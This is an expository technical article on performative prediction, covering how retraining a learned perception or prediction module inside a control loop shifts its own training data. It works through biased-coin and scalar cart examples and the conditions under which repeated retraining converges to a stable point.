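# Performative prediction and performative stability for learned modules in a control loop

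## Predictors that change the data they are judged on

Performative prediction is the branch of machine learning theory that studies predictive models whose use changes the data on which people later judge and retrain them. Most of its examples are social, such as drivers following a traffic forecast onto the recommended road, which then fills up. The same feedback can arise inside a machine that runs on a control loop, a repeating cycle of measuring and acting, when a learned model supplies one of the measurements.

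A car might have a learned module that estimates the distance to the nearest obstacle from a camera image, and a braking controller that acts on the estimate. If the module overestimates distances, the car brakes late and spends more time close to obstacles, so the drive log contains many close-range images. Engineers label these images with the true distances, perhaps from a laser scanner, and retrain the module on the log. The new module is more accurate at close range, so the car brakes earlier and close-range images become rare in the next log. The change in the module has changed the training data, even though the streets and obstacles are the same.

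Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Perceive With Confidence*, studied this problem with a four-legged robot that crosses rooms full of chairs. A pre-trained detector draws boxes around the chairs, and a planner steers around the boxes. Because the detector makes mistakes, the team enlarged each box by a safety margin calculated from the detector's errors in sample rooms. But changing the margin changes the robot's path and therefore the angles from which it views the chairs, so the old errors no longer describe the new views. A baseline that ignored this and averaged the errors over a fixed set of positions produced a margin of 0.02 metres, and in 30 physical room layouts the robot hit a chair half the time. The team's method, which guards against the worst position in each room, used a margin of 0.73 metres and stayed safe in 90% of the trials. Part of that gap is due simply to the larger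 margin, which would prevent collisions even if the robot's path had no effect on the detector's errors. A simulation gives clearer evidence that this effect matters. When the team increased the shift that the planner causes, the baseline collided more often, while their method remained safe.

### Ordinary learning, outside drift and self-caused shift

Textbook supervised learning assumes that the training examples, the test examples and the data a model meets in use all come from one fixed distribution, so a low error on held-out examples implies a low error after deployment. That implication fails in a control loop. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes a self-driving system that learns from recordings of a human driver at a yellow light. In the recordings, the previous action predicts the current one almost perfectly, because a driver who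 is braking usually goes on braking. A model that copies this pattern scores well on held-out recordings. On the road, however, one mistaken touch of the brake becomes an input to the next decision, and the car keeps braking. If the model errs at a rate e per step, its total error over T steps can grow like T²e, compared with about Te if the mistakes were independent.

That feedback occurs within a single drive, while the model stays the same. Retraining adds a second, slower feedback loop. A controller may shape even the first dataset. Lippi (2026), in *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed*, points out that engineers cannot safely record an unstable machine, such as a balancing humanoid, with its controller switched off, so some controller has to run while they collect the first data.

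Data also change for reasons unrelated to the model, such as when winter comes, the lens gets dirty, or a city fills with electric scooters. Machine learning researchers use the term concept drift for changes in the data when they make no assumption about the source. The theory assumes that the same model always produces the same distribution, so shift caused by the model stops when engineers leave the model unchanged and starts again when they retrain it. Outside drift continues either way. Engineers who mistake self-caused shift for outside drift will retrain to catch up with a change that the last retraining caused.

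Most real systems have both. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, write the data distribution at round t as a mixture,

D_t(θ) = (1 − α_t) D(θ) + α_t P_t,

where θ stands for the parameters of the deployed model, D(θ) is the part that responds to the model, P_t is the part that moves by itself, and α_t, between 0 and 1, is the outside share. With α_t = 0 all of the shift is self-caused; with α_t = 1 none of it is. The formula suits a fleet in which some cars contribute data without running the module. It suits fog less well, since fog alters every image and does not replace a fixed share of them.

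### The definitions

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) introduced the standard vocabulary. Let z be one data point, and let the loss ℓ(z; θ) be the penalty for the error that the model with parameters θ makes on z. For the car, z is an image together with the true distance, and the loss could be the squared error of the distance estimate.

The **distribution map** assigns to each θ the distribution D(θ) of the data that results from deploying that model. In the car, D(θ) describes the images and distances logged when the module with weights θ feeds the brakes. Engineers usually do not know this map, and they learn one value of it each time they deploy a model.

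With a map in place of a fixed distribution, there are two models to keep apart: the one that produced the data and the one under evaluation. The **risk** of model θ on the data that model φ produced is

Risk(θ, D(φ)) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(φ),

where E denotes the average. Perdomo and colleagues call this the decoupled performative risk and write the deployed model first; Lee and Zrnic write it second, so a formula copied from one paper into the other changes its meaning.

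When the two models are the same, the result is the **performative risk**, a model's expected loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ)).

Retraining takes the data from the deployed model φ and finds the best fit to them. As a function, this retraining map is

G(φ) = arg min over θ of Risk(θ, D(φ)),

where "arg min" means the value of θ that makes the risk smallest. Repeated retraining deploys G(φ), collects new data, fits again, and so on. A **performatively stable point** is a model that this procedure returns unchanged, because it is already the best fit to the data its own deployment produces:

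θ_PS = G(θ_PS) = arg min over θ of Risk(θ, D(θ_PS)).

The **performative optimum** is the model with the lowest performative risk of all:

θ_PO = arg min over θ of Risk(θ, D(θ)).

In the formula for the stable point, the data stay fixed while θ varies, but in the formula for the optimum, the data change with θ. This makes stability much easier to check. Engineers can collect data under the current model, fit a new one and see whether it does any better on those data. To confirm an optimum, they would need to know how every other model performs on data they could see only by deploying that model.

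### A biased coin

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. A feature X is either +1 or −1, and the outcome Y is either 0 or 1. The model predicts that Y is 1 with probability ½ + θX. The actual probability is ½ + μX + εθX, where μ is the base effect of the feature and ε is the strength of the model's feedback. The loss is the squared error. Let μ and ε both be 0.2.

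Without feedback the best model simply matches the coin, so θ = 0.20. For X = +1 it predicts a probability of 0.70. Once someone deploys it, though, the feedback raises the true probability to 0.74. The best fit to the new data is θ = 0.24, and after that 0.248 and 0.2496. In general, retraining after deploying φ gives

G(φ) = 0.2 + 0.2φ,

and the sequence settles where θ = 0.2 + 0.2θ, which is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. That is the stable point.

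The optimum takes one more step. Y − ½ is always plus or minus ½, so its square is always ¼, and the expected squared error of model θ on data from model φ works out as

Risk(θ, D(φ)) = ¼ − 2θ(0.2 + 0.2φ) + θ².

Setting φ equal to θ gives the performative risk, PR(θ) = ¼ − 0.4θ + 0.6θ². It is lowest at θ = 1/3.

| Deployed θ | Predicted probability for X = +1 | True probability for X = +1 | Next θ after retraining | Performative risk |
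|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 (ordinary solution) | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.24 | 0.194 |
| 0.25 (stable point) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.188 |
| 0.33 (optimum) | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.27 | 0.183 |

The stable model predicts the coin's true probability. The optimal model predicts 0.83 where the true probability is 0.77, but it still has the lower loss, because a larger θ makes the coin more lopsided and a lopsided coin is easier to predict.

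Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, separate the two effects by splitting the performative risk into a learning term and a steering term:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

The first term measures how well θ fits the current data, which model φ produced. The bracket measures how much the loss changes because θ moves the data. Moving from the stable point to the optimum worsens the fit to the current data by about 0.007, but the shift in the coin lowers the loss by about 0.011, for a net improvement of 0.004. Retraining cannot find this improvement because it compares models only on existing data.

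Retraining after the optimum has been deployed will even undo the gain. On the data at hand, the new model, θ = 0.27, lowers the loss from 0.183 to 0.179. After it is deployed, the coin becomes less lopsided and the loss rises to 0.186. Each further round also lowers the loss on the data available at the time, but together they bring the model to the stable point, where the loss is 0.188.

### From economic forecasts to control loops

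The economist Oskar Morgenstern raised this problem in 1928, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount. He argued that economic theory and statistics alone could not forecast the economy, because an authoritative forecast causes economic activity that changes the outcome. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices, and Herbert Simon, writing about elections, gave a partial answer. If the prediction and the outcome are both measured on the same scale from 0 to 1, and the outcome depends continuously on the published prediction, then the curve relating them must cross the line where the two are equal. A forecast at that crossing comes true even after it is published. The coin's 0.25 is one such forecast. If the outcome jumps at some value of the prediction, there may be no such forecast.

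Computer scientists came to a related problem through strategic classification, the study of people who change their features to get a better decision from a classifier. Loan applicants, for example, may rearrange their finances to suit a bank's scoring model. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, traces this research to papers from 2011 and 2016. In a paper that first appeared in 2020, Perdomo and colleagues treated strategic classification as a special case and proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point when the feedback is weak enough relative to the curvature of the loss.

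Research on performative prediction mainly concerns people. Hardt still introduces performativity as arising when people react to predictions. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) build their survey, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, around bank loans, high-school graduation and car navigation. They consider strategic classification the most commonly studied mechanism, and they know of no work that has recorded a distribution map from real deployments. Experiments use invented distributions, or real datasets with an invented response added. The theory has therefore rarely been tested against measured feedback, even for predictions about people, and anyone who applies it to a control loop has to argue that it extends to that case.

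The assumption that a given model always produces the same data distribution is easier to believe for a car than for a population of loan applicants, because a braking car does not study the module's weights or try to game them, and its brakes and tyres respond to the same command in much the same way each week. Engineers can also often simulate the car.

Dependence between states over time is harder to handle. In *Performative Control for Linear Dynamical Systems*, Cai, Han and Cao (2024) observe that the earlier performative prediction papers they review assume independent data points, whereas each state in a control system depends on all the states before it. They therefore built a more general framework, but it concerns a policy that changes the dynamics themselves, as when pedestrians behave differently around self-driving cars. A distance estimator changes only which states the car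 visits, not the physics of braking, so their results do not simply carry over.

The model also changes the outcomes in the coin example, whereas in the car example it mainly changes the inputs, which may not matter. Hardt proves that, for squared loss, the best prediction for each input does not depend on how often that input occurs, provided that the model class can fit every input separately and no deployment removes any input entirely. If every image determined the distance exactly, a module that met these conditions would need only one retraining, given enough data.

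Real modules do not meet these conditions. A blurred image is compatible with several distances, so the best single estimate leans towards those that are common in the log, which depend on the braking. A finite network trained on finite data also cannot be equally accurate everywhere. *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (Dean, Matni and colleagues, 2019) studies a controller that steers by a learned, camera-based estimate of position. It bounds the estimate's error by an amount that grows with the distance from the training data, then designs the controller to keep the vehicle close to those data. This limits the shift in the data, whereas retraining adapts the module after the shift occurs. Both approaches require engineers to know how far the visited states move when the estimate changes.

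## Writing a perception and control loop as a distribution map

Engineers have to decide what θ and D(θ) stand for in their machine before they can judge whether retraining a module is safe. One car has many distribution maps, depending on which parts the engineers hold constant and which moments they record.

### Deciding what belongs to the map

The parameters θ belong to the module the engineers intend to retrain, and most robots have several candidates. In *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) describe a delivery drone with a perception system, a module that predicts other agents' actions, a planner, and low-level controllers that drive the propellers. They point out that the robot's own behaviour can shift the data for any learned model in such a chain, not only for systems trained end to end.

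Everything outside the chosen module becomes part of D, and D is a function of θ only if the rest stays fixed. If a team updates the distance estimator and retunes the brakes in the same release, the next log reflects both changes, and the team cannot tell by comparing it with the old log how much of the difference came from the estimator. The team should therefore freeze the controller, the other learned modules and the choice of routes while it studies the estimator. Influences it cannot freeze, such as the weather, go into the outside share of the mixture that Lee and Zrnic use. The stable point then moves, and they redefine it as the surroundings change.

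The next choice is what to log. D(θ) is the distribution of the examples that reach the training set, which may differ from the distribution the machine encounters. Small drones cannot store everything they record, as Sinha and colleagues note, so someone has to choose what to keep. If a car saves only the seconds before each hard stop, a module that causes fewer hard stops also shrinks its own training set. Many teams also add each new log to the old ones, so they train on a mixture of the distributions that several past models produced, whereas the retraining map G uses data from the currently deployed model alone. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe maps with memory for such cases, in which the next distribution depends on the previous one as well as on the model.

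A log also needs correct answers, which control loops can get sooner than many social applications can. A bank may wait years to learn which borrowers default, but a laser scanner can supply the true distance at once, and a car can detect where a neighbouring car went a few seconds after predicting its path.

The loss determines which statistic of the data the next model learns to predict. If an image is compatible with several distances, a model trained with squared error predicts their mean, one trained with absolute error predicts their median, and one trained with a loss that penalises overestimates more heavily predicts a lower value. A shift in the data can move these three values by different amounts, so two teams with the same car and the same log but different losses have different retraining maps.

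Finally, engineers can index the map by the module's parameters or by its predictions. Perdomo and colleagues use the parameters, but a controller receives only the module's outputs. Swapping two hidden units of a neural network, together with their connections, changes the list of weights but not how the car drives. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) therefore writes the map as D(f_θ), where f_θ is the function from inputs to predictions. Squared error is convex in the prediction even when it is not convex in the network's weights, so the paper's convergence result can cover neural networks.

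In exchange, they need a stricter limit on how the data may move. They measure the shift with the χ² divergence, which squares the difference between two probability densities and divides by one of them. It becomes infinite if one model produces data that the other never produces. A new module that lets a car come closer to obstacles than it ever did could break this condition. The earth mover's distance, which Perdomo and colleagues use, measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into the other, so it can stay finite there.

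### Changing the inputs or changing the answers

A training example consists of an input, such as a camera image, and the right answer for it, such as the true distance. Its probability splits into two factors:

p(input, answer) = p(input) × p(answer given input).

A deployed module can change either factor. It can change how often each input occurs (the **input channel**), as with the late-braking car, or the right answer for a given input (the **answer channel**), as with the biased coin. Statisticians call a change in the inputs alone covariate shift. Kehrenberg and colleagues use the term outcome performativity when the input distribution stays the same and only the answers change in response to the module.

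The distinction matters for Hardt's 2026 result that input frequencies alone do not affect retraining, which covers only the input channel. The proof is short. Take squared error and, for simplicity, a finite number of inputs i. Let p_φ(i) be the frequency of input i when model φ is deployed, and let y be the right answer. The risk of a new predictor f on the data from φ is

Risk(f, D(φ)) = Σ p_φ(i) · E_φ[(f(i) − y)² given i],

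where the sum runs over all inputs. If the model class is rich enough, f can take any value at each input regardless of its values elsewhere, so training can minimise each term separately. For a single input, the expected squared error is lowest when f(i) equals the mean answer for that input. Multiplying the term by p_φ(i) makes it larger or smaller but leaves its minimum in the same place, provided that p_φ(i) is not zero. Hence

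G(φ)(i) = E_φ[y given i].

The frequencies have dropped out, so one retraining is enough if deployment leaves every mean answer unchanged.

Hardt proves the result for continuous inputs as well, and the same input-by-input argument works for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. It also works for a linear model if the true mean answer is itself linear in the input. Least squares then requires

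Σ(φ) G(φ) = Σ(φ) c(φ),

where Σ(φ) is the matrix of average products of the inputs and c(φ) holds the coefficients of the true mean answer. The matrix Σ(φ) changes with the deployed model, but it appears on both sides and cancels.

### Why input frequencies matter in practice

In a perception module the argument can fail because of a limited model class, missing data or ambiguous observations.

A model class is too limited when no model in it matches the true relation everywhere. Suppose the right answer for an input z is z², but the module can only fit a straight line. The best line has slope 1 on a log where z is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and slope 3 on a log where z is spread evenly between 1 and 2. Retraining therefore returns different models even though the true relation is the same in both logs. The line from the first log predicts 1.83 at z = 2, where the right answer is 4. *Models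 as Approximations, Part I* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2014) shows for linear regression in general that the fitted slopes depend on the distribution of the inputs when the true relation is curved. The problem can be hard to see in a narrow log, because a short stretch of a smooth curve is nearly straight.

Larger models reduce the fit's dependence on the input frequencies in the training log, but do not always remove it. In *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023) studied kernel ridge regression, a method that can fit very flexible curves. They proved that, as the data grows, the fit approaches the model class's best approximation for the inputs in the log. If the class contains the true function, that approximation is the true function, whatever the input frequencies. If it does not, a log with different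 frequencies leads to a different fit. Even a very flexible class can lack the true function, since smooth functions cannot reproduce a sudden jump.

Nor does a correct model class remove the need for relevant data. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) covers the favourable case, in which the class contains the truth and engineers fit it by maximum likelihood, that is, by choosing the parameters that make the logged data most probable. The fit then needs no correction for changed input frequencies. But the excess loss under the new conditions shrinks roughly as

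Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹)/n,

where n is the number of examples, and I_S and I_T measure how much information one example carries about the parameters under the old and the new distribution. If the old log says little about the parameters that matter in the new conditions, this quantity is large and the engineers need many more examples.

The extreme case is an input that never occurs. A car that always stops three metres from an obstacle logs no images from one metre away. All models that agree on the recorded images have the same loss, so the log does not determine what the next module will output at one metre. If that module generally overestimates distances, the car may reach the range where the module's estimates are arbitrary. The guarantee from Dean and colleagues requires suitably dense samples of the state space, and ordinary driving under a cautious controller may not supply them.

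Ambiguous observations cause a different difficulty. Suppose obstacles at 2 metres and 4 metres are equally likely to produce the same blurred image. If the log contains both distances equally often, the best estimate under squared error is 3 metres. If the car changes its braking so that 4 metres becomes three times as common as 2, the best estimate for the same image rises to 3.5 metres. The best estimate for a given image can therefore change even when the car alters only how often each distance occurs.

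Bayes' rule explains why:

p(state given reading) ∝ p(reading given state) × p(state).

The sensor fixes the first factor on the right, and the controller influences the second. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) calls the module's task anticausal prediction, because the module infers a cause (the state) from its effect (the reading). The paper considers a reading that equals the state plus independent noise, where the state and the noise are each spread evenly over an interval. The mean reading is then a linear function of the state, but the mean state for a given reading follows a curve whose shape depends heavily on the distribution of states.

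Label shift is a change in how often each answer occurs, while each answer still produces the same kinds of input. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes that label shift and covariate shift can hold at the same time when the input determines the answer. This would be true of a module with perfectly clear images, and Hardt's result could apply to it. For a module with noisy images, a change in the visited states affects both the distribution of images and the distribution of answers given an image.

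### Perceiving a state and predicting other agents

Even so, a perception module has only limited influence on what the correct answers are. Its later outputs cannot change the true distance at the moment the camera takes a picture. The feedback reaches the answer channel only through ambiguity in the picture, and it weakens as the sensor improves.

A module that predicts other agents is different because the outcomes it predicts happen after the machine has acted on the prediction. Suppose the module predicts that a driver in the next lane will make room. The planner begins to merge, and the driver brakes. If the module had predicted that the driver would hold speed, the planner would have stayed in its lane and the driver would have held speed. Either prediction would come true for the same input, so a better camera would not determine which one is right.

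*What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (Tran, Wu and colleagues, 2023) formally models this feedback. The predictor influences the car's next position through the planner, and the other vehicles respond to the current traffic situation, not to the prediction itself. Over a single time step, therefore, the right prediction for a fully described situation does not depend on the predictor, and the feedback runs through the input channel. Over several seconds, however, the other vehicles respond to positions that the car reaches because of the prediction, so longer forecasts leave more room for feedback through the answer channel.

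In Sinha and colleagues' delivery drone example, engineers might collect data on how other agents behave while the drone flies slowly and cautiously. If the drone then relies on the resulting model to fly aggressively, the other agents will be responding to different behavior, and the model can become dangerously inaccurate. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) makes the same point in statistical terms, noting that every policy update violates exchangeability, the assumption that old and new data are interchangeable as samples.

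Including the machine's own plan in the predictor's input is one way to keep feedback from changing the correct answer for a given input. *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2021) trains models to answer questions of the form "If I take action X, what will agent B do?" If drivers respond consistently to a given plan in a given situation, a new predictor changes how often each plan occurs but not the correct answer for that plan in that situation.

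The log limits how well this works. If the planner never merges in front of fast drivers, the log contains no examples of how they react. The plan may also be correlated with something the input omits. For example, if the planner merges mainly when the other driver is already slowing down, and the input doesn't record the slowing, merging will coincide with yielding in the log and the model will overestimate how readily other drivers yield. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) makes the general point that conditioning on an action does not by itself identify how the world would respond to an action that nobody chose. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe the same obstacle for outcome performativity. If a single model made all the predictions in the data, the effect of a prediction is hard to separate from the effect of the input that led to it.

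Simulators can remove the reaction altogether. In log replay, the surrounding vehicles repeat their recorded movements whatever the simulated car does. Yadav and Meisen (2026) warn in *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* that a car trained this way can learn to wait for a gap that the recording guarantees, when in real traffic it would have to negotiate for one. The distribution map for log replay keeps the part of the input channel that runs through the car's own position but omits the reactions of other vehicles.

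Their alternative trains a model of the car's own path on the mistakes it makes in simulation, where some vehicles react to the car and others replay recordings. Compared with training on fixed recordings, it cut collisions by up to 27.0% on one dataset and up to 79.5% on another. They tested it only against replayed traffic, so the improvement shows that the car recovers better from its own errors, but not how well it handles drivers who react.

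### The scalar loop

A small invented example, which does not come from the literature, makes the feedback in perception concrete. In this **scalar loop**, a machine tries to keep a single number x, its state, at zero. The state could be a cart's sideways distance from a painted line. At each time step the cart takes a reading, estimates its position and steers back:

- the sensor reads s = x + v;
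- the learned module estimates the state as θs;
- the controller applies the correction u = −kθs;
- the state becomes x' = x + u + w.

Here v is sensor noise and w is a random push from outside. Both have mean 0 and variance 1, and each value is independent of the other noise and of everything that happened before. The controller's gain k is fixed. The only learned parameter is θ, the weight the module gives to the reading. With θ = 1 the module uses the reading unchanged, and with a smaller θ it shrinks the reading towards zero to allow for noise.

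Engineers retrain θ and keep k, the sensor and the surroundings fixed. They log pairs (s, x) over a long run, using an accurate external instrument to measure the true x. The loss is the squared error (x − θs)². Since θ determines the whole prediction function, it makes no difference whether the distribution map is indexed by parameters or by predictions.

To find D(θ), substitute the correction into the equation for the state and write m = kθ:

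x' = x − m(x + v) + w = (1 − m)x − mv + w.

The number m is the loop gain, the fraction of the reading that the controller subtracts at each step. The three terms on the right are independent, so their variances add. If P is the variance of the state, the variance one step later is

(1 − m)²P + m² + 1.

Once the loop has settled, this equals P. Moving the terms with P to one side gives P(2m − m²) = 1 + m², and therefore

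P = (1 + m²) / (m(2 − m)).

The formula holds for m between 0 and 2. Outside that range, deviations do not die out, so the variance grows without limit and D(θ) does not exist. Inside it, D(θ) is the distribution that the pairs (s, x) settle into, which Kehrenberg and colleagues call the limiting distribution for a fixed model. Successive states still have a correlation of 1 − m, so this example also has the policy-dependent correlations over time that Cai and colleagues study. These correlations affect how long the log must be, but not the values its averages approach.

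The next step is retraining. After a deployment that produced variance P, the engineers look for the weight c that minimises the average of (x − cs)². The noise v is independent of x, so the average of xs is P and the average of s² is P + 1. The loss is therefore

P − 2cP + c²(P + 1),

which is lowest at c = P/(P + 1). Inserting the formula for P gives the retraining map:

G(θ) = P/(P + 1) = (1 + m²) / (1 + 2m), with m = kθ.

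If both noises are normally distributed, this example isolates the effect of ambiguity. The mean state for a given reading is then exactly P/(P + 1) times the reading, so a straight line can represent it. Every reading is possible under every deployment, so no inputs are missing. Hardt's cancellation also occurs, because dividing the least-squares condition (P + 1)c = P by P + 1, the average squared reading, gives the coefficient of the true mean. But that coefficient depends on P, which depends on the deployed θ.

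To find the stable points, set θ = m/k equal to G(θ). This gives m(1 + 2m) = k(1 + m²), or

(2 − k)m² + m − k = 0.

For k between 0 and 2, this equation has exactly one solution in the permitted range of m, and for larger k it has none. With k = 1.5 it becomes 0.5m² + m − 1.5 = 0, whose solutions are 1 and −3, and only m = 1 is in the range. The stable point is therefore θ = 1/1.5 = 2/3, and the state variance is P = 2. As a check, with m = 1 the next state is w − v, which has variance 1 + 1 = 2, and the best weight for that variance is 2/(2 + 1) = 2/3.

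The table shows the map at k = 1.5 for several deployed models.

| Deployed θ | Loop gain m | State variance P | Next θ after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.30 | 2.14 | 0.68 |
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.62 | 0.62 |
| 0.67 (stable point) | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.67 |
| 0.80 | 1.20 | 2.54 | 0.72 |
| 1.00 | 1.50 | 4.33 | 0.81 |
| 1.20 | 1.80 | 11.78 | 0.92 |

The sensor has a noise variance of 1 in every row, but the share of the readings' variance that comes from the state changes. At the stable point, the readings have variance 3, of which 2 comes from the state. When the module uses each reading directly as its estimate of the state (θ = 1), the cart overcorrects and swings more widely, and the state accounts for 4.33 out of 5.33. Because this share is larger, the best fit gives the readings more weight. An engineer who compared the two logs could easily conclude that the sensor had improved.

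The larger weight then raises the loop gain. Above a gain of about 0.62, a higher gain widens the swings, because the controller feeds more sensor noise into the motion and, beyond m = 1, pushes the cart past the line. Wider swings lead to a larger weight at the next fit, so the effect reinforces itself. Below 0.62, the controller is too weak to counter the random pushes, so a higher gain narrows the swings and the next fit gives the reading less weight. At k = 1.5, the reinforcement is too weak to cause runaway growth in the weight, and retraining brings θ closer to 2/3 in every row except the stable one.

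The effect depends on sensor noise being substantial relative to how much the state moves. If the state variance were 100 and the noise variance still 1, the best weight would be 0.990, and doubling the state variance would raise it only to 0.995. With no noise, the best weight would be 1 whatever the controller did. Schölkopf and colleagues recommend learning how states produce readings and then applying Bayes' rule. In the scalar loop, this means measuring the sensor's noise once and calculating the weight from the current P, without collecting new labels. The feedback remains, because deploying the new weight changes P again.

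## Checking whether repeated retraining converges

In the coin example, and in the scalar loop at k = 1.5, every retraining brings the model closer to the stable point. In other systems, retraining can alternate between two models forever or move the parameters further from the stable point each time. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining must converge under a certain condition, and most later results either relax that condition or describe what happens when it doesn't hold.

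### The convergence theorem

The theorem makes two assumptions about the loss, which engineers choose, and one about the distribution map, which they mostly have to accept.

The loss must be **smooth**. The gradient of the loss with respect to θ at a data point z determines the direction and strength of the adjustment that training on z makes to θ. A loss is β-smooth if moving the data point by one unit changes this gradient by at most β. The original theorem also assumes a limit on how fast the gradient changes with θ, but the proof does not need this assumption, and *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) restates the theorem without it.

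The loss must also be **strongly convex**, meaning that for every data point it curves upward in θ at least as sharply as the parabola γθ²/2, for some γ > 0. Such a loss has a single lowest point, and the size of its gradient is at least γ times the distance from that point.

Finally, the distribution map must have bounded **sensitivity**. For every pair of models θ and θ′,

W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖,

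where W₁ is the earth mover's distance and ‖θ − θ′‖ is the ordinary distance between the two parameter vectors. If changing one parameter by 0.1 shifts all the logged distances up by 0.3 metres, then ε is at least 3.

Under these assumptions, retraining satisfies

‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ ρ‖θ − θ′‖, with ρ = εβ/γ.

If the contraction factor ρ is below 1, there is exactly one stable point, and repeated retraining approaches it from any starting model:

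‖θ_t − θ_PS‖ ≤ ρᵗ‖θ_0 − θ_PS‖.

The factor does not depend on the units of the data. If engineers switch from metres to centimetres, ε becomes a hundred times larger and β a hundred times smaller. A small ε is therefore not very informative unless the loss is also known.

### Why the theorem holds

Suppose that engineers deploy two models, θ and θ′, and retrain on each of the two logs. Call the retrained models G and G′. Let g(φ) be the average gradient of the loss at parameters φ on the log from θ, and g′(φ) the same average on the log from θ′. Training ends where the average gradient is zero, so g(G) = 0 and g′(G′) = 0. (The published proof also covers a minimum at the edge of the permitted parameter range, where the gradient may not be zero.)

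The proof bounds one quantity, g(G′), from both sides. This is the gradient at one retrained model on the log that belongs to the other. Strong convexity gives the lower bound, because the gradient grows by at least γ per unit of distance from the minimum at G:

‖g(G′)‖ ≥ γ‖G′ − G‖.

For the upper bound, subtract g′(G′), which is zero. The difference g(G′) − g′(G′) compares the averages of the same function over two sets of data. The function changes by at most β per unit of movement in the data, and the data have moved by at most ε‖θ − θ′‖, so

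‖g(G′)‖ ≤ εβ‖θ − θ′‖.

Combining the two bounds and dividing by γ gives the theorem's inequality. The minimum of a strongly curved loss moves little when the data change a little, so curvature brings the retrained models closer together. If ρ is below 1, this effect is stronger than the shift in the data, which moves the models apart.

If a round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two parameter vectors by at most ρ < 1, the Banach fixed-point theorem guarantees exactly one stable point θ′, which retraining leaves unchanged. Each round then multiplies the distance from the current parameters to θ′ by at most ρ, so repeated retraining converges to θ′.

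### How many rounds it takes

For the coin, the squared error has second derivative 2 in θ, so γ = 2. Changing the outcome from 0 to 1 changes the gradient by 2, so β = 2. Raising θ by one unit would move 0.2 of the probability from one outcome to the other, so ε = 0.2. The contraction factor is therefore 0.2, which is the coefficient of φ in the coin's retraining map, 0.2 + 0.2φ.

The coin's ordinary solution, 0.20, lies 0.05 from the stable point. To come within 0.0001, retraining must shrink this distance by a factor of 500. Three rounds shrink it by a factor of 125 and four by a factor of 625, so four are enough. Perdomo and colleagues give a simpler but looser formula,

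t ≥ ln(‖θ_0 − θ_PS‖/δ) / (1 − ρ),

where δ is the required accuracy. Here it gives 6.21/0.8 = 7.8, or eight rounds. With ρ = 0.9, the same improvement could take 59 rounds, which is almost five years for a team that retrains once a month.

Data that do not respond to the model make convergence faster. Lee and Zrnic show that when a share α of the log comes from outside sources, the contraction factor falls from ρ to (1 − α)ρ. If half the data come from cars that do not run the module, a factor of 1.5 becomes 0.75. But the stable point may then move as the outside data change, so the models would need continued retraining to stay near it.

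The theorem also assumes that each log describes D(θ) perfectly. For finite logs, Perdomo and colleagues prove only that retraining reaches a small neighbourhood of the stable point, and only if ρ is below ½. The number of examples they require grows roughly as (1/(εδ))^m, where m is the dimension of a data point. With εδ = 0.1 and only ten dimensions, this is already ten billion, so the guarantee has no practical value for camera images. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) avoids this growth for a variant of retraining that ends by choosing at random among the models trained so far.

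### What goes wrong without the assumptions

Perdomo and colleagues also show that none of the assumptions can be dropped. For each one, they construct a system that violates it and never converges under repeated retraining.

"Performative Prediction" gives an example in which repeated retraining fails to converge because the loss is not strongly convex. The loss is βyθ, with θ between −1 and 1, and deploying θ produces the outcome y = εθ, where β and ε are positive. The stable point is 0. If the first model is slightly above 0, the outcome is slightly positive, and the loss is lowest at θ = −1. Deploying −1 makes the outcome negative, so the next model is 1, and after that the models alternate between −1 and 1. This happens however small ε is, because the loss is linear in θ and the sign of the outcome alone determines which end of the range minimizes the loss.

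Retraining can fail in the same way when the loss has a sharp corner. In the second construction, the corner's position depends on the outcome, and retraining alternates between 2 and −1/(2ε).

The remaining case keeps both conditions on the loss but has too much feedback. With the squared loss (y − θ)² and the outcome y = 1 + εθ, β equals γ, so ρ = ε, and retraining gives

θ_{t+1} = 1 + εθ_t.

At ε = 1, the parameter rises by 1 in every round, and there is no stable point. At ε = 2, the stable point is −1, but a parameter that starts at −0.9 moves to −0.8, −0.6, −0.2 and 0.6, and keeps rising without limit.

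These examples show that no weaker version of the assumptions would guarantee convergence for every system, but a system that doesn't meet the assumptions may still converge.

### Controllers with a cutoff

Some systems have no finite sensitivity. In another example from Perdomo and colleagues, the model is a single prediction θ between 0 and 1, with squared loss. The outcome is always 0 if θ is at least ½, and always 1 if θ is below ½. After deploying 1, engineers log only zeros, so they retrain to 0. They then log only ones and retrain to 1, and the cycle repeats. No stable point exists, because the best fit to the logged outcomes is always on the other side of ½ from the deployed prediction.

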